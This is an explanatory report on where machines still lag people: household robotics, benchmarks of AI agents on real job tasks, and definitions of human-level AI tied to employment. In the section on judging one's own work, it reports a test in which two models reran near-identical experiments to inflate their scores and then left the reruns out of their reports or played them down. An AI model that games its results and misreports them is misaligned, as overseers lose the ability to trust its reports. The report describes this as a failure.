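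Each of these steps depends on forces that a camera can't detect. If the robot pinches too lightly, the towel slips, and if it reaches too far, it picks up two layers instead of one. People feel cloth begin to slip and tighten their grip without thinking about it. A robot without touch sensors has to work out what is happening from the camera image, and its own hand often blocks the view.

Cloth is also hard to describe. Six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, are enough to locate a rigid mug and its handle. A towel can bend anywhere, and recording the positions of just 1,000 points on it takes 3,000 numbers. Many of those points are hidden inside folds, and every pull changes the numbers. Figure considers such descriptions too unreliable, so its network maps camera images directly to movements.

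Small errors then compound over a long task. If a robot has to put away 14 toys and succeeds with each one 96 per cent of the time, its chance of putting them all away is 0.96¹⁴, or about 56 per cent. If it notices each miss and can try once more, its chance of success with each toy rises to 99.84 per cent, and its chance of finishing rises to about 98 per cent. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them. But a robot trained only on perfect demonstrations has no examples of what a room looks like after a mistake.

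### How robots learn to move

Most of the leading systems are vision-language-action models, which use a single network to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", into movements of the robot's joints. Developers train the network much like a language model, but to predict a demonstrator's next movement instead of the next word. They combine several kinds of training because none is sufficient alone.

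| Source of training | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A person operating the robot by remote control | Exact joint movements, matched to what the robot's cameras saw | Speed, since every hour of data occupies a robot and an operator |
| Sensor gloves | Hand movements from ordinary homes, without a robot | Movements of the rest of the robot's body |
| Video of people | A great variety of rooms and objects | Forces, and movements that fit a robot's hands |
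| Simulation | Huge numbers of attempts with no breakages | Realistic friction and cloth |
| Reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and a score rewards success | Experience of its own mistakes | A reliable score for many household jobs |

Remote control gives the most directly usable data, but collecting it is slow. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), a contest in simulated homes, gives entrants 20,000 remote-controlled demonstrations totaling 1,950 hours, about as long as one person is awake in four months.

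Gloves are a cheaper way to record skilled hand movements. Sunday, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, makes one for about $200 with nearly the same structure and sensor layout as its robot's hand, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Volunteers wear it while doing housework. The robots then practise on their own and learn to correct their errors.

Video works best for skills that involve little contact. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms entirely from first-person video recorded by people. Simulation is useful for balance and walking, because a simulated fall does no damage. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training the part of the system that controls balance in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. The company varied the conditions at random so that the real world would fall within the range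 the system had trained on.

General knowledge also helps. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated two-armed robots on puzzles such as picking up a bank card lying flat on a table, which is easier if the robot first pushes the card to the edge. GPT-6 Astra controlled the arms without training on these tasks and succeeded 35.0 per cent of the time. The best specialised robot model managed 13.4 per cent, even after training on 50 human demonstrations. When the researchers changed the scene so that the obvious solution no longer worked, their success rates fell to 27.7 and 9.3 per cent.

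The specialised model did better at a task with dominoes, by 86 to 70 per cent. Astra's overall lead suggests that robots are held back partly by not understanding what to try, and that language models can provide this understanding without any extra hours of remote control. But neither Astra nor the specialised model could do the hardest tasks, such as building a tower with a ball on it.

### Where the 12 per cent figure comes from

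Household robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to the most widely quoted figure. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples, and Margondai and colleagues cite the figure as evidence of a lasting human advantage.

The main text of the *AI Index Report* attributes the figure to the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest, in which software controlled a simulated robot in simulated houses. The best team completed 12.4 per cent of tasks in full, and scored about 26 per cent when partial success was counted. The report's highlights contrast this with a score of 89.4 per cent on RLBench, another simulated test. RLBench's tasks are short, such as stacking a few objects, while BEHAVIOR's are whole chores that can involve several rooms. Because both tests are simulations, this explains the difference in scores better than the gap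 between tidy laboratories and unpredictable homes, which is the explanation given in the highlights.

Results also varied widely between tasks. Stanford's *Past Events* page lists 50 tasks for the 2025 contest, and Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge* reports that the winning system almost solved some of them but failed all ten attempts at others. The average is a fair measure of how well the software of 2025 handled long simulated chores, but it is weak evidence about robots in real kitchens. The 2026 contest has 100 tasks and ranks teams by a score that includes partial credit, so its winning score won't be directly comparable with 12.4 per cent.

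### Homes and factories in late 2026

Robots have since done much better on a few chores in real homes. Conditions differ so much between tests that the percentages mean little unless the conditions are given too.

| Test | Was the place new to the robot? | Could a person step in? | Length of task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR contest, 2025 | New test cases in simulated homes | No | A whole chore, about 7 minutes in the demonstrations | 12.4% completed |
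| Figure, September 2026 | Yes, 30 homes | Yes, but the attempt then counted as a failure | Tidying 13 to 15 toys, making a bed or folding towels | 56% completed |
| Sunday, autumn 2026 | Yes, 20 homes | Yes, by remote control | About 15 garments per session | No remote control for 99.8% of working time |
| Figure's parcel sorting | No | Not stated | One hour without a break | About 95% accuracy |
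| Warehouse picking | No | Yes, when the robot asked for help | One item at a time | Over 99% reliability |

Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its Helix 2.5 model. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the robot had learned its three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. Only finished jobs counted as successes. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). It was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

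Sunday's figure is higher partly because it measures something else. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that the company's wheeled robot, Memo, folded 1,860 items over several weeks in the homes of people from its waiting list. A remote operator had to help for only 0.2 per cent of the time, and the robot never broke down. These results are good evidence that Memo can work almost unaided in a stranger's home, but they don't show how neatly it folded the clothes, although in July Sunday had reported a success rate of over 99 per cent in unfamiliar homes. Memo also did only one chore, while Figure's robot had to walk around, bend down and handle both hard and soft objects.

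Factories and warehouses are easier because their owners can arrange everything to suit the robot. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on particular tasks for Epoch AI in February and found robots already in commercial use for picking items of different weights and fragility. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, can handle books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, though it works in an area without people. Their figure of over 99 per cent for such work comes from interviews with roboticists.

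A humanoid robot from Figure also spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Stanford HAI reports that it loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. This shows that the robot could keep doing one fixed task, but not that it could switch to a different one.

Assembly is much further behind. As of February, no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and the view is poor. In the closest attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a robot in Berkeley positioned planks while a person did all the screwing. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a slow robot can still finish the laundry while its owner is at work. They considered speed a smaller obstacle than robots' difficulty with new objects and places.

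### Why driving came first

Driving, a standard example of a non-routine task, depends on both sight and movement. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 230 kilometres of desert. The most successful vehicle got about 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005. Google began a driverless car project in 2009, and the project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

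By late 2025 Waymo was providing about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, according to Stanford HAI. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided about 11 million driverless rides that year, almost three times as many as in 2024. Large-scale use came about two decades after the desert race, and these services still mostly operate in good weather, with people off-site who can take over.

Driving was easier to automate than housework for several reasons. A taxi company can choose which streets to serve, map them in advance and stop service in a snowstorm, while a household robot has to deal with whatever is in its owner's home, including things left on the floor. A car has few controls, mainly steering, acceleration and braking, while a humanoid robot has dozens of joints. A car also has to avoid touching other objects, not handle them, so it can manage without a sense of touch.

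Driving data was also easier to collect. Any car with cameras and the right sensors can record what its driver sees and does with the wheel and pedals, so ordinary journeys provide demonstrations at little extra cost. When someone folds a shirt, there is normally no equipment recording what they see and how their hands move.

Driving is harder than housework in one respect, because a driving mistake can kill someone, while a robot that drops a towel can pick it up. Household robots may therefore be useful well before they are as reliable as driverless taxis. Rivière and Denain think that a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with over 90 per cent reliability could find a large market even at about $20,000.

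Driving also weakens the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox as a forecast of which skills will be hard to automate. Driving is recent, but it relies on the evolutionarily old skills of seeing and steering a body through space, and machines became good enough at these skills to drive once engineers limited where and when they had to do so.

### Does robotics need more data or better hands?

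Many robot companies believe they mainly lack data. On this view, robotics is roughly where language models were before developers trained them on the internet, and could advance quickly with a comparable amount of movement data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) similarly argues that the biggest challenge is coping with new places and objects, rather than agility or dexterity.

Companies are now paying for that record. Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year on people who film themselves doing chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success*). 腾讯科技 reports that the collection, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, it gains as many hours of recordings in one hour as there are in the whole set of BEHAVIOR demonstrations.

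Figure's test in the 30 homes is the best evidence that such recordings help. The company trained two versions of its model on the same demonstrations of the three chores, but first trained one of them on Index. That version succeeded 56 per cent of the time, and the other 9 per cent.

The failure rate only halved, from 91 to 44 per cent, so the sixfold increase in success is less dramatic than it sounds. Reaching 99 per cent success would mean cutting failures by another factor of 44. The weaker version also started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous model started from a network already trained on pictures and text. The experiment therefore shows that Index is much better than no earlier training, but not how much it adds to the usual training on pictures and text.

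Others think that better hands must come first. Human hands contain thousands of touch receptors, but most recordings of people don't capture touch. If robots need a sense of touch for fine work, even a huge collection of video will lack the most important information. Figure has added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips and cameras to its palms, which suggests that it doesn't think data is enough either. Rivière and Denain quote a roboticist who called turning a key "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". A robot from Physical Intelligence has nevertheless unlocked a door with a key, though it took about five times as long as a person would and there is no sign that it could open a different lock.

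Remote control can test which side is right about a particular task. If a skilled operator can do the job through the robot's own cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough and the robot needs better training. People have already folded plenty of laundry this way, because developers collect many of their demonstrations by remote control, so the case for data is strong for laundry. It is weaker for work such as cabling inside a computer case, where a robot's hand may not fit and its cameras can't see the socket. If an expert operator can't do that job, more demonstrations won't help until someone builds a better hand.

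## Which parts of real jobs do machines still fail at?

Connecting cables inside a computer case takes nimble fingers in a cramped space, and Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford expected both requirements to protect jobs from computers. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated which American occupations computers could take over. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those judgements from nine ratings in O*NET, the database Schaal later used, and applied it to 702 occupations. The model put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

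The nine ratings stood for three "bottlenecks", kinds of work that engineers didn't know how to automate.

| Bottleneck | What Frey and Osborne measured | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped or awkward positions | Mostly holds for handling objects, much less for perception |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts | Gone in mathematics, holds in part where quality is a matter of judgement |
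| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others | Gone for persuasion in typed conversation, holds for care that needs hands |

Creative work has changed the most. Frey and Osborne's model gave mathematicians and application developers less than a 5 per cent chance of automation, and accountants 94 per cent. They thought creativity was hard to automate mainly because people can't state their creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. That was a good argument, but it fits some creative work better than others. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify that a formal proof is correct, but nobody has an equivalent checker for a clear chart or an interesting research question.

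### Testing machines on finished work

Frey and Osborne rated occupations without testing any machines. A newer kind of test gives machines tasks from real jobs. Professionals supply a task they have done on the job, the instructions and files they started from, and the result they produced. The machine gets the same instructions and files, and somebody compares its result with the professional's and decides whether it is good enough.

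GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and produce work such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Another expert from the same occupation compares the machine's work with the human's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the machine wins or ties. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a score of about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes as parity with experts.

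The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture and animation. The projects took freelancers more than 6,000 hours in total. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Current models would probably do better, so the kinds of failure the index found are now more useful than the score.

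ORGWorld, a newer test, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20 per cent. The top two scores are consistent with 39 and 31 days out of 56, a small enough sample that the gap between them could be partly luck, but both models' lead over the bottom 13 is too large to explain that way.

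### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5 was tested on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. It won or tied about 39 per cent of comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the difference between the results can't be explained by one benchmark having tested newer models.

The index tested different work from GDPval. A GDPval task comes with a full brief and usually asks for one or two office documents. A freelance project can require a set of architectural drawings or an animated video. These take longer to make and use file types that agents in 2025 had trouble producing or inspecting. An agent that can't play back a video it has made, for example, may not notice that part of it is missing. About 46 per cent of the failures on the index involved work below professional standard, and about 36 per cent involved incomplete or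 malformed products.

The rule for success matters just as much. Many tests use a rubric, a list of requirements that the finished work should meet. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a machine has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will average 82 per cent, but its chance of meeting all 20 is

0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02.

If a task has 20 independent requirements, a machine must meet each one about 96.6 per cent of the time to have an even chance of a flawless result. Real requirements aren't independent, since one bad decision can break several at once. Even so, a machine can easily meet most requirements on average and still produce almost no work that an employer would accept as it stands.

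Test designers also choose different jobs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval's designers were wrong to select fields by their share of the economy, because many tasks can't justify the price of a leading model. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, where they expect the best models to matter most. This is a sensible way to track progress in the leading models, but it would be a poor way to measure how much of the economy they could automate.

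These tests leave out most jobs. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI, compared 29 benchmarks with the O*NET list in *A benchmark map of the US economy*. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had at least one task covered by five or more test questions. That includes 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners. The rest of this section is therefore mostly about desk work.

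### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, so the people who normally do that work can mark the results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of the test. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, AI data centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. Each got one attempt, with no human help.

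In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 per cent of the rubric's requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count that score as a failed task, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. They also warn that it doesn't mean the machines are 65 per cent of the way to automation, since the missing requirements may be the hardest ones.

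In November Hong reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

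The "any task" result sounds a little worse than it is. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once machines can do it, machines will always fail everything that remains. Epoch also applied the standard it sets for its own staff, which a competent newcomer might miss on a first attempt too. But the failures are more believable than most because the graders knew exactly what they needed from the work.

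### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's agents do research tasks that its employees give them. It estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

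The 25 per cent success rate is surprising because software is supposed to be what machines do best. Serving code has to run fast on particular hardware and work with a lot of existing software, and a mistake may appear only under heavy use. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, means watching logs and graphs for signs of trouble that somebody has usually seen before. This difference may explain the gap, though OpenAI's categories are too broad to prove it. If it does, the number of outside constraints the result has to satisfy matters more than whether the task counts as "coding".

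The 46 per cent figure may also be too high for research work in general, because employees choose what to delegate and have little reason to delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

### Choosing what matters

Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked it for a graphic. The model had the data and could draw, but it included so much information that the chart didn't communicate anything clearly. A human designer produced a simple one.

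Models showed the same weakness in research, where they could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments worth running. METR's staff had also found no use for the AI tests that models designed. This fits the explanation that work is harder to automate when a program cannot score it. For example, a program can check whether a chart's numbers are right, but judging whether they are worth showing takes an experienced reader.

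Part of the problem may also be knowing what counts as good work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked the model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, couldn't always tell whether the model lacked taste or he had failed to explain what he wanted.

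### Judging one's own work

Fable was better at doing the work on the Auden course than at seeing what was wrong with it. It corrected each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't found any of them itself.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake at Epoch. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own draft isn't a reliable way to catch such errors.

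Models also write bad reports by leaving out or playing down problems they have already noted. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the recent paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower method, and Fable achieved none. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. They noted in their private reasoning that this would inflate the results, yet Sol's report left out the reruns and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

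Astra seems to have misjudged its experiment, while Fable and Sol produced misleading reports even though their own reasoning contained the relevant facts. An employer has to check everything in either case. Better judgement would help with Astra's problem, but preventing misleading reports calls for training that doesn't reward a good-looking score.

### What nobody mentioned

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and tests, describes a case from its test of tax work. Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax purposes. American rules usually let a seller exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if she has lived in the property for at least two of the previous five years. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) reports that an agent correctly told Anna that either date would qualify.

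The agent didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because from then on the five-year period would include less than two years of her living there. She hadn't asked about that, but sales are often delayed, and a good accountant would have warned her. The agent had already done the same calculation for the other two dates, but it didn't recognize that she needed to know how to avoid losing the tax break.

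This is one example from a company with something to sell, so it can't show how often agents make such omissions. The omission resembles some models' failure to use information they had about the shopper with the mouldy crisps.

### Long work without correction

A task's length alone is less of an obstacle for machines than it was. Mantell and Stewart describe tests on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that requires many decisions and long stretches of unaided clicking. GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of games at the basic difficulty and 17 per cent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. In a game, the screen shows the effect of every move, so an agent soon has evidence if its plan is going badly.

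Office work often has no such signal. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, part of a publishing routine that takes him about two hours. One agent transferred the main text but invented the footnotes and put them in the wrong format, and nothing on the screen marked them as false. On another task, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 around forty comments on a draft article over two rounds, and it fixed some faults but added new ones.

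Those agents are now old, and computer use has improved quickly. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. Fable completed 39 days on ORGWorld, which suggests that the best agents can often work through a whole day. But it failed to complete three days in ten, a failure rate that an employer would notice in a worker.

### Unable, or not allowed?

An agent can fail because it lacks a password, a document or somebody's permission, rather than the ability to do the task. Having a skilled person operate a robot remotely can show whether its hardware or its training is at fault, and a similar test works for office jobs. If an expert with the same files, accounts and permissions would also have failed, the failure isn't evidence that the machine can't do the work.

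Epoch's test largely meets this condition because the models had accounts and the background information a newcomer would have, but other cases don't. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming local projects. It then collected public agendas from 201 local governments and asked permission to send them records requests. Mollick stopped it there, so nobody knows whether it could have run the business. He had it build a demonstration instead, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return.

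However, people sometimes deny a machine permission to do a task because it has performed badly. While one of Ho's agents was garbling the footnotes, its cursor passed over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. An owner who then blocks the agent from using that button is responding to its mistakes. The American insurers' rule that a physician must make the final reading of a scan is different, because it would apply even to a program that never made a mistake.

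### What call centres can and can't confirm

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to shrink if machines can hold a conversation. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, reports that employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

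The fall in employment is what one would expect from partial automation, and its start in rich countries fits the cost comparison that limited Nissan's use of robots in India. But the fall is small compared with how much language models improved between 2023 and 2026, so employment is a very slow measure of their ability, if it is one at all. The Philippine industry association says its contact centre and business process firms even added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as *The Straits Times* reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

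Job numbers depend on too many things besides what machines can do. A company can replace its staff with a chatbot that does the job badly if customers put up with it, or keep its staff because a contract has two years to run. Cheaper service can also preserve jobs by leading customers to call more often, much as cheap cloth kept weavers in work. The Revelio figures would contradict a claim that machines had already taken over the whole job everywhere, but they don't show which part of a call a machine still gets wrong.

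### A provisional order

The table ranks abilities from hardest to easiest to automate. The last column rates the evidence for each ability's rank.

| Ability | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Handling unfamiliar or flexible objects, especially in tight spaces | Figure's robot failed at 44% of chores in new homes, and assembly is further behind | Strong |
| Building up skill in one workplace over months | Models rely on notes while their weights stay fixed | Moderate, since hardly any test lasts that long |
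| Choosing what matters in open-ended work | Epoch's tasks and METR's rejected test designs | Moderate, from small but consistent tests |
| Judging one's own work | Misread experiments and a preference for the model's own output | Moderate |
| Following and comparing details in a picture | Best score of 10.6% on ActiveVision, against 96.1% for people | Moderate, without the newest models |
| Acting on what nobody has stated | The tax deadline and tests of theory of mind | Weak |
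| Working for a day without correction | Fable 5.2's 69.6% on ORGWorld | Moderate, and changing fast |
| Timing and tone in speech | Low scores in a spoken Turing test | Weak, from older models |
| Persuading and naming emotions in writing | Wins over expert debaters and higher scores than most people | Strong |
| Calculation, formal proof and puzzles with fixed rules | Checked proofs and near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Strong |

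The top and bottom of the table are fairly secure, but the middle could change within months. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65 to 82 per cent between October and November, though the two scores are comparable only if Epoch kept the tasks and marking the same.

The middle rows also depend on one another. A robot that notices a dropped toy can pick it up, and a model that recognised a cluttered chart or a suspicious result could try again. A machine that judged its own work better would therefore also do better on long and open-ended tasks, even if its first attempts did not improve.

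## Is a machine human-level when it can do people's jobs?

Ranking abilities cannot settle how many of them a machine needs to count as human-level. Job-based definitions instead count a machine as human-level if it can do people's paid work, since employers already judge every day whether somebody can do a job.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson proposed the best-known definition of this kind in 2005, in an article that the Foresight Institute quotes at length. He wanted an "employment test" to replace the Turing test. To pass, AI programs would have to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson took examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, among them paralegal, financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher,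 and marriage and family counsellor. He expected some colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these. "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" he replied, since people do all of them.

Nilsson also wanted machines to pass without a special program for each job. In a passage quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), he called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with fairly little built in and can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was not such a system. Before it could work in a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram it and people would have had to score new data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person whenever they face a new sort of task.

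Nilsson's demand that a machine be able to learn new jobs matters because 1,500 separate programs could do every job on his list and be useless at the next job somebody invented. The demand also makes the test fairer to machines. *What is AGI?*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, concedes that probably no single person could pass exams for a long list of jobs. But a person can learn a new job.

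Today's language models meet about half of his demand. GPT-6 Astra can solve puzzle games, do office work and control simulated robot arms without anyone rewriting it for each task. But it can't learn a job over months as an apprentice does, except by keeping notes.

### Later definitions

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", a term they coined because "human-level" provoked resistance. They defined it as machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...", but one expert replied that they didn't know what a typical human was.

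The research group AI Impacts kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but set a much higher standard in its surveys from 2016. It defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks where being human is an advantage. It asked other respondents about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

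OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted on the blog monkfrom.earth, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most detailed recent definition.

| Definition | How much work | Physical work | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | The jobs people ordinarily do | Included | An acceptable standard | Not stated |
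| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | Most professions | Not stated | A typical human | Not stated |
| HLMI, 2016 | Every task | Not excluded | Human workers | Below human cost |
| Full automation of labour, 2016 | Every occupation | Included | Human workers | Below human cost |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Humans | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | A professional at the 90th percentile | Up to 5 times human cost |

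### A definition in a contract

For several years OpenAI needed a definition of AGI for legal reasons, because Microsoft had exclusive rights to its technology until AGI was reached. The wording in OpenAI's charter was too vague for this purpose. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

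In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause in April 2026, and Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, according to The Decoder.

Profit is easier to count than jobs, but it is a poor measure of what a machine can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that replaces nobody. It could also earn very little from a system that could do every job, if rivals sold the same thing for less. The threshold was partly a matter of judgment, because somebody would have had to decide whether a system could generate profits it hadn't yet made. An expert panel would have faced the same difficulty unless the contract gave it a criterion.

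### What the wording leaves open

Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. Geographer and retail salesperson each count as one job on Nilsson's list, though far more people work in shops than as geographers. The charter's "economically valuable work" suggests a third measure, in which an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of dishwashing.

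In late 2026, the answer depends most on whether physical work counts. Machines clearly fail any definition that includes the work of dishwashers and roofer's helpers, given how often robots fail at chores in unfamiliar homes. If only desk work counts, the answer depends on which workers the machines are compared with. In Epoch AI's tests, some models matched a contractor on one task, but none matched an employee. Matching a typical worker is also a much lower standard than matching one at the 90th percentile. The Forecasting Research Institute is inconsistent about the standard, because a footnote to its summary describes the target as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

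Whether a machine counts as human-level can also depend on its cost. AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes a machine that can do what a person does at any price, such as ten billion dollars a year, from one that costs no more than the person. The cheaper machine is the one that matters for jobs and economic growth, but the expensive one could still matter for safety, since it might do great harm long before it was cheap enough to work in an office. GPT-6 Astra's most expensive run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost about 17 times what human testers earned, so it would have exceeded a limit of five times human cost.

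The last choice is whether to define human-level AI by what machines could do at work or by what they actually do. Nilsson first wrote of machines performing jobs, then settled for the capability to automate them, partly because many of the jobs would disappear anyway. Machines may be able to do jobs years before they actually do them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. It gives only a 50 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) goes further and argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

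### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Forecasts based on these definitions differ by decades, but most come from different people in different years. AI Impacts made a cleaner comparison by putting its two questions to random groups of the same researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers and compares them with earlier rounds. The table gives the year by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of each milestone.

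| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is a large task or a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but there are several clues in the survey.

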